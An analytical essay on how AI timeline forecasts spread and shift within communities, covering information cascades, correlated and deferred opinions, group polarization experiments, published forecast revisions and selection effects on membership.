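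A stated probability reveals more. If Ada had announced "70%", Ben would have announced 84% if his evidence agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't. Carla could have inferred his evidence from his number, added her own, and announced a number from which Dan could infer hers, so nobody's evidence would have been lost. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one.

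For this reason, a strict cascade is less likely in stated timelines than in career or grant decisions. It can still happen because people round their forecasts, and "I have 2030 timelines" is nearly as coarse as a change of job. Carla's decoding also works only if she knows that Ben had heard Ada before he spoke. If she treats his 84% as independent of Ada's 70% and combines the two, she counts Ada's evidence twice and gets 93%, when their combined evidence supports only 84%.

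### What a hundred forecasts are worth

Double counting, which means treating several opinions that rest on one source as if they were independent evidence, requires neither a queue nor coarse choices. A comment under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* gives a nice example. In 2018 the commenter spoke to more than a dozen people who thought AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. They believed it because a lot of smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter followed this up with a couple of people, and the trail led back to Demis Hassabis. (The commenter has forgotten what the ability was.)

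Suppose hearing Hassabis's forecast raises a listener's probability from 50% to 70%. If twelve people repeat it to her and she treats them as independent, she multiplies her odds by 7/3 twelve times and arrives at about 26,000 to 1. She should still be at 70%, because all twelve are repeating his opinion. AI did reach the level in question about a year later, so Hassabis and his dozen followers were right, but their agreement hadn't made his forecast any more likely to come true.

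Most opinions are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Statisticians deal with the cases in between by using r, the correlation between forecasters' errors. If n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of s², and the errors of any two of them have correlation r, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent forecasters would have r = 0, and their average an error variance of s²/n. So the correlated group is only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

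effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred forecasters whose errors are weakly correlated, with r = 0.1, count as 100 / 10.9, or about 9, independent forecasters. Adding more like them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. The 101st raises it from 9.17 to 9.18. An equally accurate outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it by 1, if whoever combined the forecasts gave hers the right weight. With r = 0.5, the original hundred count as about two independent forecasters.

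In the formula, r measures how correlated forecasters' errors are, not how much their forecasts agree. A hundred astronomers will give the same date for the next solar eclipse because they are all right, so their agreement doesn't show that ninety of them are redundant. We can't measure r directly for AGI forecasts because we won't know anyone's error until AGI arrives. The best available substitute would be to check whether the same people miss in the same direction on questions that resolve sooner. The formula also assumes that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, but the errors of two colleagues who share a model are surely more correlated than those of two strangers.

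### Who defers to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that timeline communities were double counting opinions on a large scale. He thought that few people who reported timelines had worked them out themselves, and that everyone treated everyone else's view as independent when all of the views came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", a number he gave as an illustration and not a count. He feared that members would think the question was nearly settled because they kept hearing the same answer, and that people who talked to each other most would drift to similar dates for no good reason. He allowed that it can be useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions.

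*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computing power it would need, with the human brain as one point of comparison.

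These five people may be only three independent sources. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because he thought their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Yudkowsky in a second cluster with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and Kokotajlo alone in a third. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named more often. If so, there was more deference than the survey could detect.

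However, Clarke found more variety among the names than he had expected, and more people who relied on themselves. This is only weak evidence against his original suspicion, because anyone could answer, and people with views of their own may have been keener to do so. A commenter pointed out that respondents might not like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own, so the survey may only record whom people claim to defer to. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person, and he let them decide how much thought makes a view their own. We can learn from the survey who was influential among 91 volunteers, but not even roughly how many sources the community had.

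Deference to these people extended beyond dates. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The essay contained few substantial arguments, and the post's writer couldn't imagine it having nearly as much impact if someone else had written it.

Nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's survey, but there are newer signs of who defers to whom. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast, still describes Cotra as very influential for her work on timelines. Yet around the end of 2024, Cotra wrote in a forum comment that she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to other engineers there and at METR. She thought they understood the main conceptual arguments as well as she did, and they had far more practical experience with the latest AI systems. By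 then, anyone still deferring to Cotra was partly deferring to them, perhaps without knowing it.

In the same comment, Cotra described making a choice similar to Carla's. She had found AI agents useless in her own life, and wondered whether impressive test results would take longer than expected to matter in the real world. She couldn't tell, and said she was largely going along with her social circle, which thought this wasn't a big deal. So her own evidence pointed to later dates, but she largely followed the people around her. Unlike Carla, whose evidence is lost in the model, Cotra described hers in public, so other people could still take it into account.

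By 2026 the most important shared source may have been METR's graph of how long the tasks are that AI can complete. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander uses it as one of his main grounds for giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Many other people in these communities use the graph too, and 80,000 Hours calls the line of research behind it "super influential". People who draw their own conclusions from the graph aren't deferring to one another, but if it turns out to be a bad guide to AGI, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and the formula will apply to them just as it applies to people who copy.

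Forecasters who work together are an even clearer case. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. (An automated coder is AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.) The two men follow the same news and published a forecasting model together, so it is unsurprising that their forecasts moved together. The new evidence may well have justified the change, but a reader should count the two shifts as little more than one person changing his mind.

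### Did copying make timelines longer?

The cascade model doesn't favour early dates over late ones, although critics of the San Francisco view tend to assume that copying brings dates forward. Kokotajlo discussed this in a forum exchange when Cotra's published median was in the 2050s. The other participant worried about a cascade towards short timelines, because Kokotajlo seemed to be treating his early dates as the consensus when almost nobody had defended them in public. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a big problem, but thought they were one of the main reasons timelines in his community were as long as they were.

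He offered two pieces of evidence, both of which he called weak. The first was a poll of people who had read his post about what AI could do with a trillion times as much computing power. He asked them for two timeline forecasts, an independent impression based on the arguments alone and an all-things-considered view that also gave weight to what others believe. The independent impressions were notably shorter. The second was that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so publicly, or were evasive about their reasons, because they thought the reasons could be dangerous if they spread. He added that short timelines carried more stigma because the wider public considers them crazier than long ones.

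The poll suggests that other people's opinions made these readers' dates later. But if the members of a group defer only to one another, and each moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, their forecasts bunch together and the average does not change. For the average to move later, the respondents must have given weight to people with later dates than their own, such as Cotra or the AI researchers in surveys, or thought that the rest of the community expected AGI later than it really did. Deferring to a survey of researchers is not a cascade, and may even be wise. People who had chosen to read Kokotajlo's post were also probably more inclined than most to form the impression that AGI would come early.

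His point about silence is closer to the mechanism in the model, because evidence that people keep to themselves can't influence anyone else. If people with short timelines kept quiet, everyone who deferred to the visible forecasts would have ended up with dates that were too late, judged by what the community as a whole believed. Such silence was more plausible then than it is now, since Kokotajlo has since co-written *AI 2027*, one of the best-known AI forecasts, and laboratory heads publicly give early dates. If silence distorts the picture today, people at the laboratories with late dates might be the ones keeping quiet, but nobody has polled them on it.

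### To defer or not to defer

Forum users were still arguing about this in 2026. The LessWrong post *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* describes how its writer had more or less given up on having any. The writer thought Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter, had spent thousands more hours on the question and had better information, and so saw little chance of improving on their forecasts. The writer had considered, "only half joking", assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the selected forecaster's timeline.

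If sixty people each rolled a die to choose which of six forecasters to follow, the group would benefit, because its members would base their careers on six different forecasts instead of all relying on the most famous forecaster. But a survey of those sixty people would still contain only six opinions, and none of the sixty would notice if their forecaster made a mistake.

The post objects to blind deference on the grounds that it can't be neutral. Deferring to superforecasters assumes that a good record on other questions matters most, deferring to laboratory heads assumes that inside information does, and either assumption needs defending. The writer also says that surveys and prediction markets are only as good as their participants' independence, and concludes that people should defer "mindfully", which means learning enough about the arguments to know why the experts believe what they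 do. This is sensible, but it passes over the main difficulty. In the queue, Carla gains from following Ada and Ben, and telling her to think harder won't change her odds, but her choice hurts Dan and the others behind her.

In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues for taking other people's forecasts seriously, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be justified in a narrow range of dates. To hold a narrow range, you would have to think that your equals hardly ever see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do so half the time. Ord concludes that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

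Deferring to people who disagree with you widens your range of dates, while deferring to twenty people who agree with you and all got their view from the same source narrows it for no good reason. Ord and Clarke can therefore both be right about what deference does to confidence, though Clarke feared it would make people overconfident. A commenter on Ord's post reports that deference makes their distribution a bit broader and the median later, which is the direction Kokotajlo described, but also raises their probability of very early dates.

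### Reporting two numbers and a source

The commenter suggests solving Carla's problem by giving the public something close to the forecast held before deferring to others, to avoid feeding a cascade. Clarke's post recommends that people say how they arrived at their timelines and whom they are deferring to, and ask others the same. Someone might say, for example, that she put her own numbers into Cotra's model for half an hour, got 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts the model's assumptions. Together, these suggestions amount to reporting an independent impression, an all-things-considered view, and the sources of both.

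In the model, this would solve the problem completely. Carla could make her own best choice by following the crowd, and still help Dan most by telling him that her evidence pointed the other way. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their queue with one in which people can see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. In that second queue, a long enough run of contrary evidence always reverses the group's choice.

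Outside the model, it is hard to say what a person's independent impression is. The commenter who reports near-independent numbers admits that the impression can't be fully separated from other people's views, because it came from talking to many people. Under Clarke's post, another forum user describes a subtler problem. Someone hears that AI is so many years away for certain technical reasons, and believes she is responding to the reasons when she is using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The reasons she hears are also filtered, since the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. Clarke replies that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference. He is right by the usual definition, but two people persuaded by the same one-sided selection of arguments will still make the same mistake.

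People also disagree about which number to give first. In another forum exchange, one participant said that people should share their own view without deferring to others, even if this makes them wrong more often, because listeners learn more from it. A critic replied that groupthink also affects the independent impressions of people in a bubble, and suggested arguing from your own view but acting partly on everyone else's. This suggestion seems right, and it fits the model, in which the trouble comes from using one signal for both arguing and acting.

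The sources are probably the most useful item in the report. They are easier to state honestly than an impression free of influence, and they reveal a problem that the two numbers don't show. Suppose twenty engineers each report an independent impression of about 2032, and none of them has deferred to anyone. Their numbers alone would look like strong evidence. If they add that nineteen of the impressions rest on METR's graph, a reader can count the graph once, check whether it is a good guide to AGI, and ask the twentieth engineer what she based her impression on.

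## Group polarization in like-minded discussion

People who expect AGI early may expect it even earlier after talking with one another, even if none of them copies anyone or distrusts outsiders. Psychologists call this group polarization and have produced it in experiments since the 1960s. The subjects were often students or members of the public who briefly discussed something they had rarely considered before, so the results may not apply to people who have argued about AGI for years.

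### From the risky shift to group polarization

In his 1961 master's thesis at MIT, James Stoner tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He gave people dilemmas with a safe option and a risky one. In a well-known one, an electrical engineer with a secure job gets an offer from a new company that would pay him more but might fail. Each person privately marked the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should accept, and then the group discussed the dilemma and agreed on an answer. The groups tended to accept worse odds than their members had accepted on average, a result that became known as the risky shift.

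Researchers later wrote dilemmas that made groups more cautious. In one, a young father with a low-paid job is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares. Most people lean towards advising him against it, and do so more strongly after discussion. Discussion seemed to strengthen whichever leaning a group already had. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni named this effect group polarization in 1969. In their study, French students who already liked their president and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them.

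The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea of group polarization to politics in "The Law of Group Polarization". According to the summary in *Users' polarisation in dynamic discussion networks*, he thinks like-minded groups become more extreme because their pool of arguments is limited and because members tend to adopt one another's attitudes. He expects this especially when a group can define itself against another group, or when its members already hold extreme opinions. AI timeline communities could easily meet both conditions.

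*Knowledge through social networks* points out that "polarization" can mean either that people's opinions move apart or that a single group moves towards an extreme. These two meanings often conflict, because people who all move to the same extreme end up closer together.

Only the second meaning matters here, and *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) defines it by measurements before and after discussion. All the members must start on the same side of a neutral point, and discussion must move the group's mean further away from that point. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, an experiment on the disposal of soil from Fukushima, turns this into an index:

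P = (mean after − mean before) × S

S is 1 if the group started above the neutral point and −1 if it started below. On a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5, a group that moves from 4.5 to 5 has P = 0.5, and so does a group that moves from 2.5 to 2. A negative P means the group became more moderate.

Calendar years have no neutral point. A group whose median forecast is 2033 leans early compared with LEAP's experts, whose median was 2050, but late compared with colleagues who say 2028. Whether we should expect discussion to move the group's median earlier or later depends on which comparison its members have in mind.

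The mean is also a poor measure for timelines because a few people give very late dates. Suppose four forecasters have median years of 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2044, which gives a mean of 2035. If they talk and all settle on 2033, the mean moves two years earlier, even though they have only converged on the group's original median. A group median that moves earlier is a better sign of polarization.

### Why discussion moves people

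*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) describes persuasive arguments theory and social comparison theory as the two most widely accepted explanations of group polarization. According to persuasive arguments theory, people who lean one way usually know more arguments for that side than against it, but they don't all know the same ones. When they talk, each hears more new arguments for the side she already favoured than against it, and what she learns moves her view further in that direction.

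Social comparison theory holds that a group can polarize without hearing any new arguments. People want the group to think well of them, so they find out where it stands and take a position slightly further in the direction it admires. If everyone at a party admires people who take AI seriously, a guest who arrived with a median of 2034 might say 2032 after hearing three others say 2033. This effect should be stronger in public statements than in private written estimates.

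A third account is about group identity. People who think of themselves as members of a group move towards their idea of a typical member, and they exaggerate what sets the group apart from its rivals. In 1990 Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson found support for the prediction that a group facing a cautious rival would become riskier, and that one facing a risky rival would become more cautious. By the same reasoning, AI safety researchers who compare themselves with sceptical professors should move to earlier dates, and those who compare themselves with salesmen who exaggerate what AI can do should move to later ones.

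Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein tested the first two theories against each other in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. In their experiments, 455 undergraduates discussed issues in groups split about evenly between two sides. The two halves should move apart if people mainly want to impress their own side, but move together if people mainly respond to arguments, because each half hears arguments it had been missing. The halves moved much closer together. The groups also showed some ordinary polarization, but it was small in comparison.

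This result doesn't carry over well to AI. Worried and sceptical forecasters hardly converged in the mixed discussions described earlier, even after many hours, perhaps because they had already heard most of the arguments or were more invested in their views than undergraduates were in theirs.

Before they published the experiments with split groups, Burnstein and Vinokur had claimed that new arguments alone could adequately explain polarization. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that the desire to compare well with others motivates the shift and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur rejected this criticism the same year in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*.

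Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review largely settled the debate in favour of both explanations. When he combined the published tests, the average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. The correlations measure how closely each process was linked to the shift, not how far groups moved. Isenberg thought arguments matter more when a question has a correct answer and the group wants to find it, while comparison matters more for questions of taste or value and in groups that want harmony. AGI timelines have a correct answer, but nobody can look it up yet, so a forecaster at a party may care more about harmony than she would if the answer were due next week.

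People can also talk themselves into a stronger view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Expressing a view repeatedly made it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated and used one another's arguments. An AI researcher who explains her 2030 forecast at twenty events might therefore become surer of it without hearing anything new.

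The way a group frames its question may matter too. In an experiment reported in *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks*, people bet on sports teams, first alone and then after discussion. Groups that backed the favourite increased their bets more than groups that backed the underdog, although both should have had new arguments to share. The paper proposes that people argue about one quantity, such as a team's chance of winning, but decide on another, such as how much to bet. Two people who seem to nearly agree on a team's chances may still want to bet very different amounts.

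Suppose three forecasters have median years for AGI of 2028, 2033 and 2038, but they argue about the chance of AGI by 2040, which they put at 90%, 75% and 55%. The middle forecaster's median is five years from each of the others, but her probability is closer to that of the forecaster with the earliest date. Those two may therefore form a majority and persuade the third to join them at about 2030. The group would then have moved about three years earlier because it discussed probabilities instead of years.

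### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the experiment most like the case of San Francisco. The researchers recruited 63 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They turned away people whose politics didn't fit their city's reputation and put the rest into small groups, usually of six, with others from the same city.

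Everyone first gave private opinions on three issues: an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each issue and tried to agree on an answer. Afterwards, everyone gave private opinions again.

The people from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. On the treaty, for example, the Colorado Springs groups began close to neutral and ended up opposed. The final answers were private, so people were not merely going along with the group in public. The discussions left the two cities further apart, and *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* also reports that opinions within the groups became more alike.

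Schkade and colleagues used the cities only to find like-minded people, whom they then screened to make sure, so their experiment doesn't show whether living among like-minded people in San Francisco has the same effect on AI timelines. They also had no mixed groups, and no groups whose members thought about the issues without talking. The second omission matters because other experiments have found that merely thinking about an issue can make people's opinions on it more extreme. And the three issues are mostly about values, so we can't tell whether the discussions made anyone more or less accurate.

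### How reliable is the effect?

Psychologists have found group polarization many times. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop asked high-school students to discuss racial issues in groups that were all relatively prejudiced or all relatively unprejudiced, and the gap between the two kinds of group grew. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany, and almost all found the effect. The experiments included estimates of probability, which are closer to AI timelines than political opinions are. The results supported persuasive arguments somewhat more than social comparison as an explanation for polarization.

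Discussion can shift a group's views in one direction without polarizing them. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members in total. The juries awarded systematically higher damages than their median member had wanted beforehand. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. The jurors' ratings of how severely to punish the defendant did polarize, because discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

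Arguments about AGI could also have a rhetorical asymmetry, since it is easier to make a vivid case from a new model's astonishing performance than from obstacles that nobody has found yet. If they do, discussion would move even a university department with a median year of 2060 toward earlier dates, whereas polarization would move it later. We would need forecasts from before and after discussion, in groups with late dates as well as groups with early ones, to distinguish the two effects.

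Discussion also made the jury awards more erratic. Members of one jury may come to agree while different juries end up further apart, and the same could happen across the offices of an AI company.

Polarization seems to be weaker in well-established groups and in groups that discuss problems they know well, which describes most timeline communities. The results for online discussion are mixed. In 2002 one experiment found that people polarized more when they could not see or identify one another, while another, which followed more realistic discussions for two weeks, found less polarization than expected. A forum where the same people have argued about AGI since 2009 may not behave like the groups in either experiment.

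### When a group should move

Suppose four people all know the same argument for late AGI. Each also knows two arguments for early AGI that nobody else in the group has heard. The arguments are independent, and each one changes the odds by a factor of 2. Starting from even odds, each person has

2^2 / 2^1 = 2, or 2 to 1, which is 67%

They meet and tell one another everything they know. Each now has eight arguments for early AGI and still only one against:

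2^8 / 2^1 = 128, or 128 to 1, which is 99%

The group has polarized sharply, but nobody has made a mistake. They would be wrong to stay at 67% after hearing six good new arguments. *Making better decisions in groups*, a research review, similarly says that it may make sense to strengthen a weak preference after hearing new arguments for it.

Now suppose that all four had known the same two arguments for early AGI from the start. They have no new arguments to share, so they should leave at 67%. If they leave at 99% anyway, perhaps because each counted an argument again every time a friend repeated it, they are overconfident. A survey before and after the meeting would show a move from 67% to 99% in both cases.

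A more worrying case lies between these two. Each person knows two arguments for early AGI and one for late AGI, and nobody else knows any of the three. They all start at 67% again. If they shared everything, they would reach

2^8 / 2^4 = 16, or 16 to 1, which is 94%

But the mood in the room favours early AGI, so each member keeps her argument for late AGI to herself. Each then knows eight arguments for early AGI and only her own against it, and leaves 99% confident in early AGI. The group was right to become more confident, but it went too far, and its members now put the chance that they are wrong at about 1 in 130 instead of 1 in 17. A researcher could test for this by asking everyone to write down their arguments before the meeting and then checking which ones came up.

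### Before and after in timeline communities

If group polarization affects an AI timeline community, discussion among members whose forecasts lean early should move their median forecast earlier and narrow the range. Narrowing alone would be weak evidence of polarization, since compromise also brings forecasts closer together.

Nobody seems to have published a like-minded group's AI timelines from before and after a discussion. The audience at the Harvard evening with Nate Soares answered questions before and after, but the questions were about the risk of catastrophe, and the audience listened to a speaker and a critic. Asking people only afterwards whether a discussion changed their minds would not be enough. When Jessica Keating and colleagues had like-minded people discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president, the participants underestimated how far their views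 had moved because they misremembered what they had thought before.

The organisers of a meeting like the Summit on Existential Security could easily collect the missing data. On arrival, they could ask everyone for a median year, then randomly assign half of them to discuss timelines while the rest discussed something else. They could ask everyone again privately at the end of the meeting and a month later. The group that didn't discuss timelines would control for any AI news that came out during the meeting.

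The evidence so far is only anecdotal. In a forum argument about whether timeline forecasts are useful, one commenter said that timeline models sometimes imply later dates than the "vibes" at AI companies and Bay Area house parties. We would expect this if conversation pushes people towards early dates. But the commenter was comparing parties with models, and we don't know what the guests thought before they arrived. People who expect early dates may go to more parties, or talk more when they get there. The models' dates could also be too late. The commenter was also defending forecasting models, which they thought had been useful to the community.

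In the same argument, the leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said that people are drawn to discussing timelines because they want to have the "right" answer and because it feels like a game. If she is right, timeline discussions are well suited to social comparison. Elsewhere, another forum user described imminent AGI as an "attractor state" that is hard to pull people out of, and suggested that fear reinforces itself as it spreads through the network. The user admitted not knowing which timelines were right. Both people were unhappy with how others discuss timelines, and neither gave an example of a forecast that changed.

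The AI Futures Project provides better evidence of the effects of discussion, because its members have worked together for some time and publish separate forecasts. Those forecasts don't fit the prediction that discussion narrows the range of views. In the summer of 2026, a reader pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had not converged. Lifland agreed that the gap in years had stayed about the same and called this somewhat concerning. The reader added that the ratio between their expected waiting times had grown. In a hypothetical case, if two forecasters expect AGI in four and eight years and neither changes their date, two years later they expect it in two and six years, and the ratio has risen from 2 to 3.

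Talking to colleagues also seems to have moved Kokotajlo to a later date, at least on one important point. A simple model that the group published that summer forecasts an automated coder from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and thought it would have to reach 20. The model assumes that the amount above 1 keeps doubling, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

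log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. The longer doubling time puts the automated coder about 21 months away instead of about 15. He might not have used exactly 3.6 months if he had never spoken to them, but their influence pushed his estimate back by up to half a year.

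His co-authors corrected their full model in the same direction. Lifland moved its dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Brendan Halstead, who published his forecasts with the group for the first time, lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. The three are a like-minded group with early dates, yet most of their adjustments were toward later dates. Unlike people in a typical private conversation, though, they knew their forecasts would be public.

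### Do the dates only move earlier?

If repeated discussion were the main influence on a community's timelines, its predicted dates should keep moving earlier until they could not move any further. We can check this prediction against published revisions, although they don't isolate the effect of discussion.

The longest public record comes from Metaculus. One of its questions asks when developers will announce the first general AI system. Among other things, the system must pass a long, adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. The table below gives approximate median years for this question and revisions by the AI Futures authors.

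| Period | Forecast | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 to spring 2023 | Metaculus, first general AI system | 2050s to early 2030s | Earlier |
| During 2025 | Metaculus, first general AI system | About 2031 to about 2033 | Later |
| April to November 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 to about 2030 | Later |
| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Earlier |
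| Summer 2026 | AI Futures authors, automated coder | Slightly earlier | Earlier |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, despite the scenario's title, and over the following months he moved it about two years further out. By the summer of 2026 he had moved his forecast earlier again, with a median for AI that matches top experts less than two and a half years away. His forecasts have therefore not moved steadily earlier, and neither have Metaculus's.

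These reversals show that people in timeline communities can move later as well as earlier, but discussion could still have a smaller effect in pushing forecasts earlier. Forecasters might have moved even later in 2025 if they had spent less time with people who expected AGI soon. Discussion could also make a community overreact to news, becoming too excited after an impressive model and too gloomy after a disappointing one. Forecasts would then tend to overshoot and come back. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier, but a single change of direction is far too little evidence to distinguish overshooting from a reasonable response to news that pointed in different directions.

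Some forecasts change because forecasters adopt a different assumption, not because they change their beliefs about AI. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures authors decided that their forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They had been unclear about this before, and some had already been using that assumption. A forecaster who had previously allowed for regulation would now give an earlier date without having become more optimistic about the technology.

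Even a large move towards earlier dates may be a sensible response to evidence. Metaculus's forecast dates moved about two decades earlier during a period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts surveyed conference researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and their date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Most of these researchers are outside the Bay Area's AI social scene. They may have discussed AI with colleagues, but they work in many countries and institutions, so it is more likely that they reacted to the same new models than that they polarized separately at the same time. This comparison doesn't show whether Metaculus users moved by the right amount.

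One way to look for distortion without waiting for AGI is to check whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. A forecaster who weighs evidence correctly can't predict which direction her next revision will take on average, because if she could, she would revise her forecast now. A new model should therefore change her forecast only if it surprises her. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had changed the AI Futures forecasts, the reply was that it hadn't, because the forecasters already expected more powerful models every few months.

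The same rule applies to conversations. If people on their way to a retreat can correctly predict that they will all come home with earlier dates, either they have failed to use something they already know or they expect the retreat to mislead them. In the example of the four people with private arguments, anyone who knew that the other three had each reached 67% from different arguments could have moved to 99% before the meeting. An organiser could therefore ask each guest on arrival which date she believes now and which date she expects to believe when she leaves.

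## Selection of members and messages

A group can hold unusual beliefs even if its members never influenced one another. For example, if 200 of 1,000 AI researchers have short timelines, and a new community attracts 30% of them and 5% of the other 800, it will have 60 members with short timelines and 40 without. A minority view among the researchers is then the majority view in the community.

The calculation is easiest in odds:

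odds inside = odds among all researchers × (joining rate with short timelines / joining rate of the rest)

If 200 of 1,000 people have short timelines, and 30% of them join a group compared with 5% of the rest, the odds that a member has short timelines are (200 / 800) × (0.30 / 0.05) = 1.5, or a 60% share of the group. This sixfold difference in joining rates can build up from weak preferences. If people with short timelines are only 1.5 times as likely as the rest to get through each of five stages, the ratio after all five is 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6, and 65% of those who remain have short timelines.

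Selection sorts people by belief without changing anyone's mind. After the community forms, 60 members and 140 of the 900 researchers outside it have short timelines, so the total is still 200. If the total later rises to 300, something must have changed people's minds. Selection also doesn't explain why the first 200 had short timelines. Reading the community's forum for years may have persuaded some of them before they joined.

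### From choosing a career to answering a survey

The first filter is people's choice of field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes a person's timeline partly to knowledge and partly to other factors, such as general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Both groups should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts.

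AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares groups' forecasts using a Machine Intelligence Research Institute dataset of public predictions. For each person, it takes the first year in which they seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. In predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The evidence is thin because it includes only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the other groups. The statements also span at least 12 years, and people who predict in public are self-selected. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

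AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gap. If selection explains it, most of the error should lie with the smaller group. For example, suppose 1,000 people predict 2050 on average, and 100 of them, whose average is 2032, leave to work on AGI. The remaining 900 then average 2052. The two groups are 20 years apart, but the 900 are only two years from the original average. This assumes that the original average was right, which nobody knows. The bias would matter little if surveys covered each group in proportion to its size, but 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those were of AGI researchers.

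The filter is probably stronger in AI safety, because people choose that work based on what they expect from AI. A forum commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI late seldom become AI safety leaders like those at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The commenter added that people who worry about the harms of present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit. The commenter thought the summit selected for concern about AI even more than for the expectation that AGI will arrive soon.

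Moving to the Bay Area may filter people by timeline again, though the strength of this effect is a guess. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 has more reason to live near the laboratories now than someone who expects it in 2060. But engineers also move for the pay, and if people with all sorts of timelines do so, the effect is small.

Departures can also change a community's mix of forecasts. If 10% of the members with short timelines leave each year, and 30% of the others do, the original 60 members with short timelines and 40 others become about 49 and 20 after two years, so the share with short timelines rises from 60% to 71%. Annual surveys would show the community drifting towards earlier dates, which looks like group polarization, although no member changed their forecast. Departures can also have the opposite effect. Daniel Kokotajlo expected very early dates when he left OpenAI, and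 if many people like him leave a laboratory, its median forecast becomes later.

Event organisers choose among those who remain. One critic of the Summit survey, who objected to its results on priorities rather than timelines, complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, recommended memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. An organiser accepted that the event selected people for their focus on existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many guests had probably answered before reading them. Another forum user suggested checking whether the guests included the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought. None of the published answers on timelines was later than 2045.

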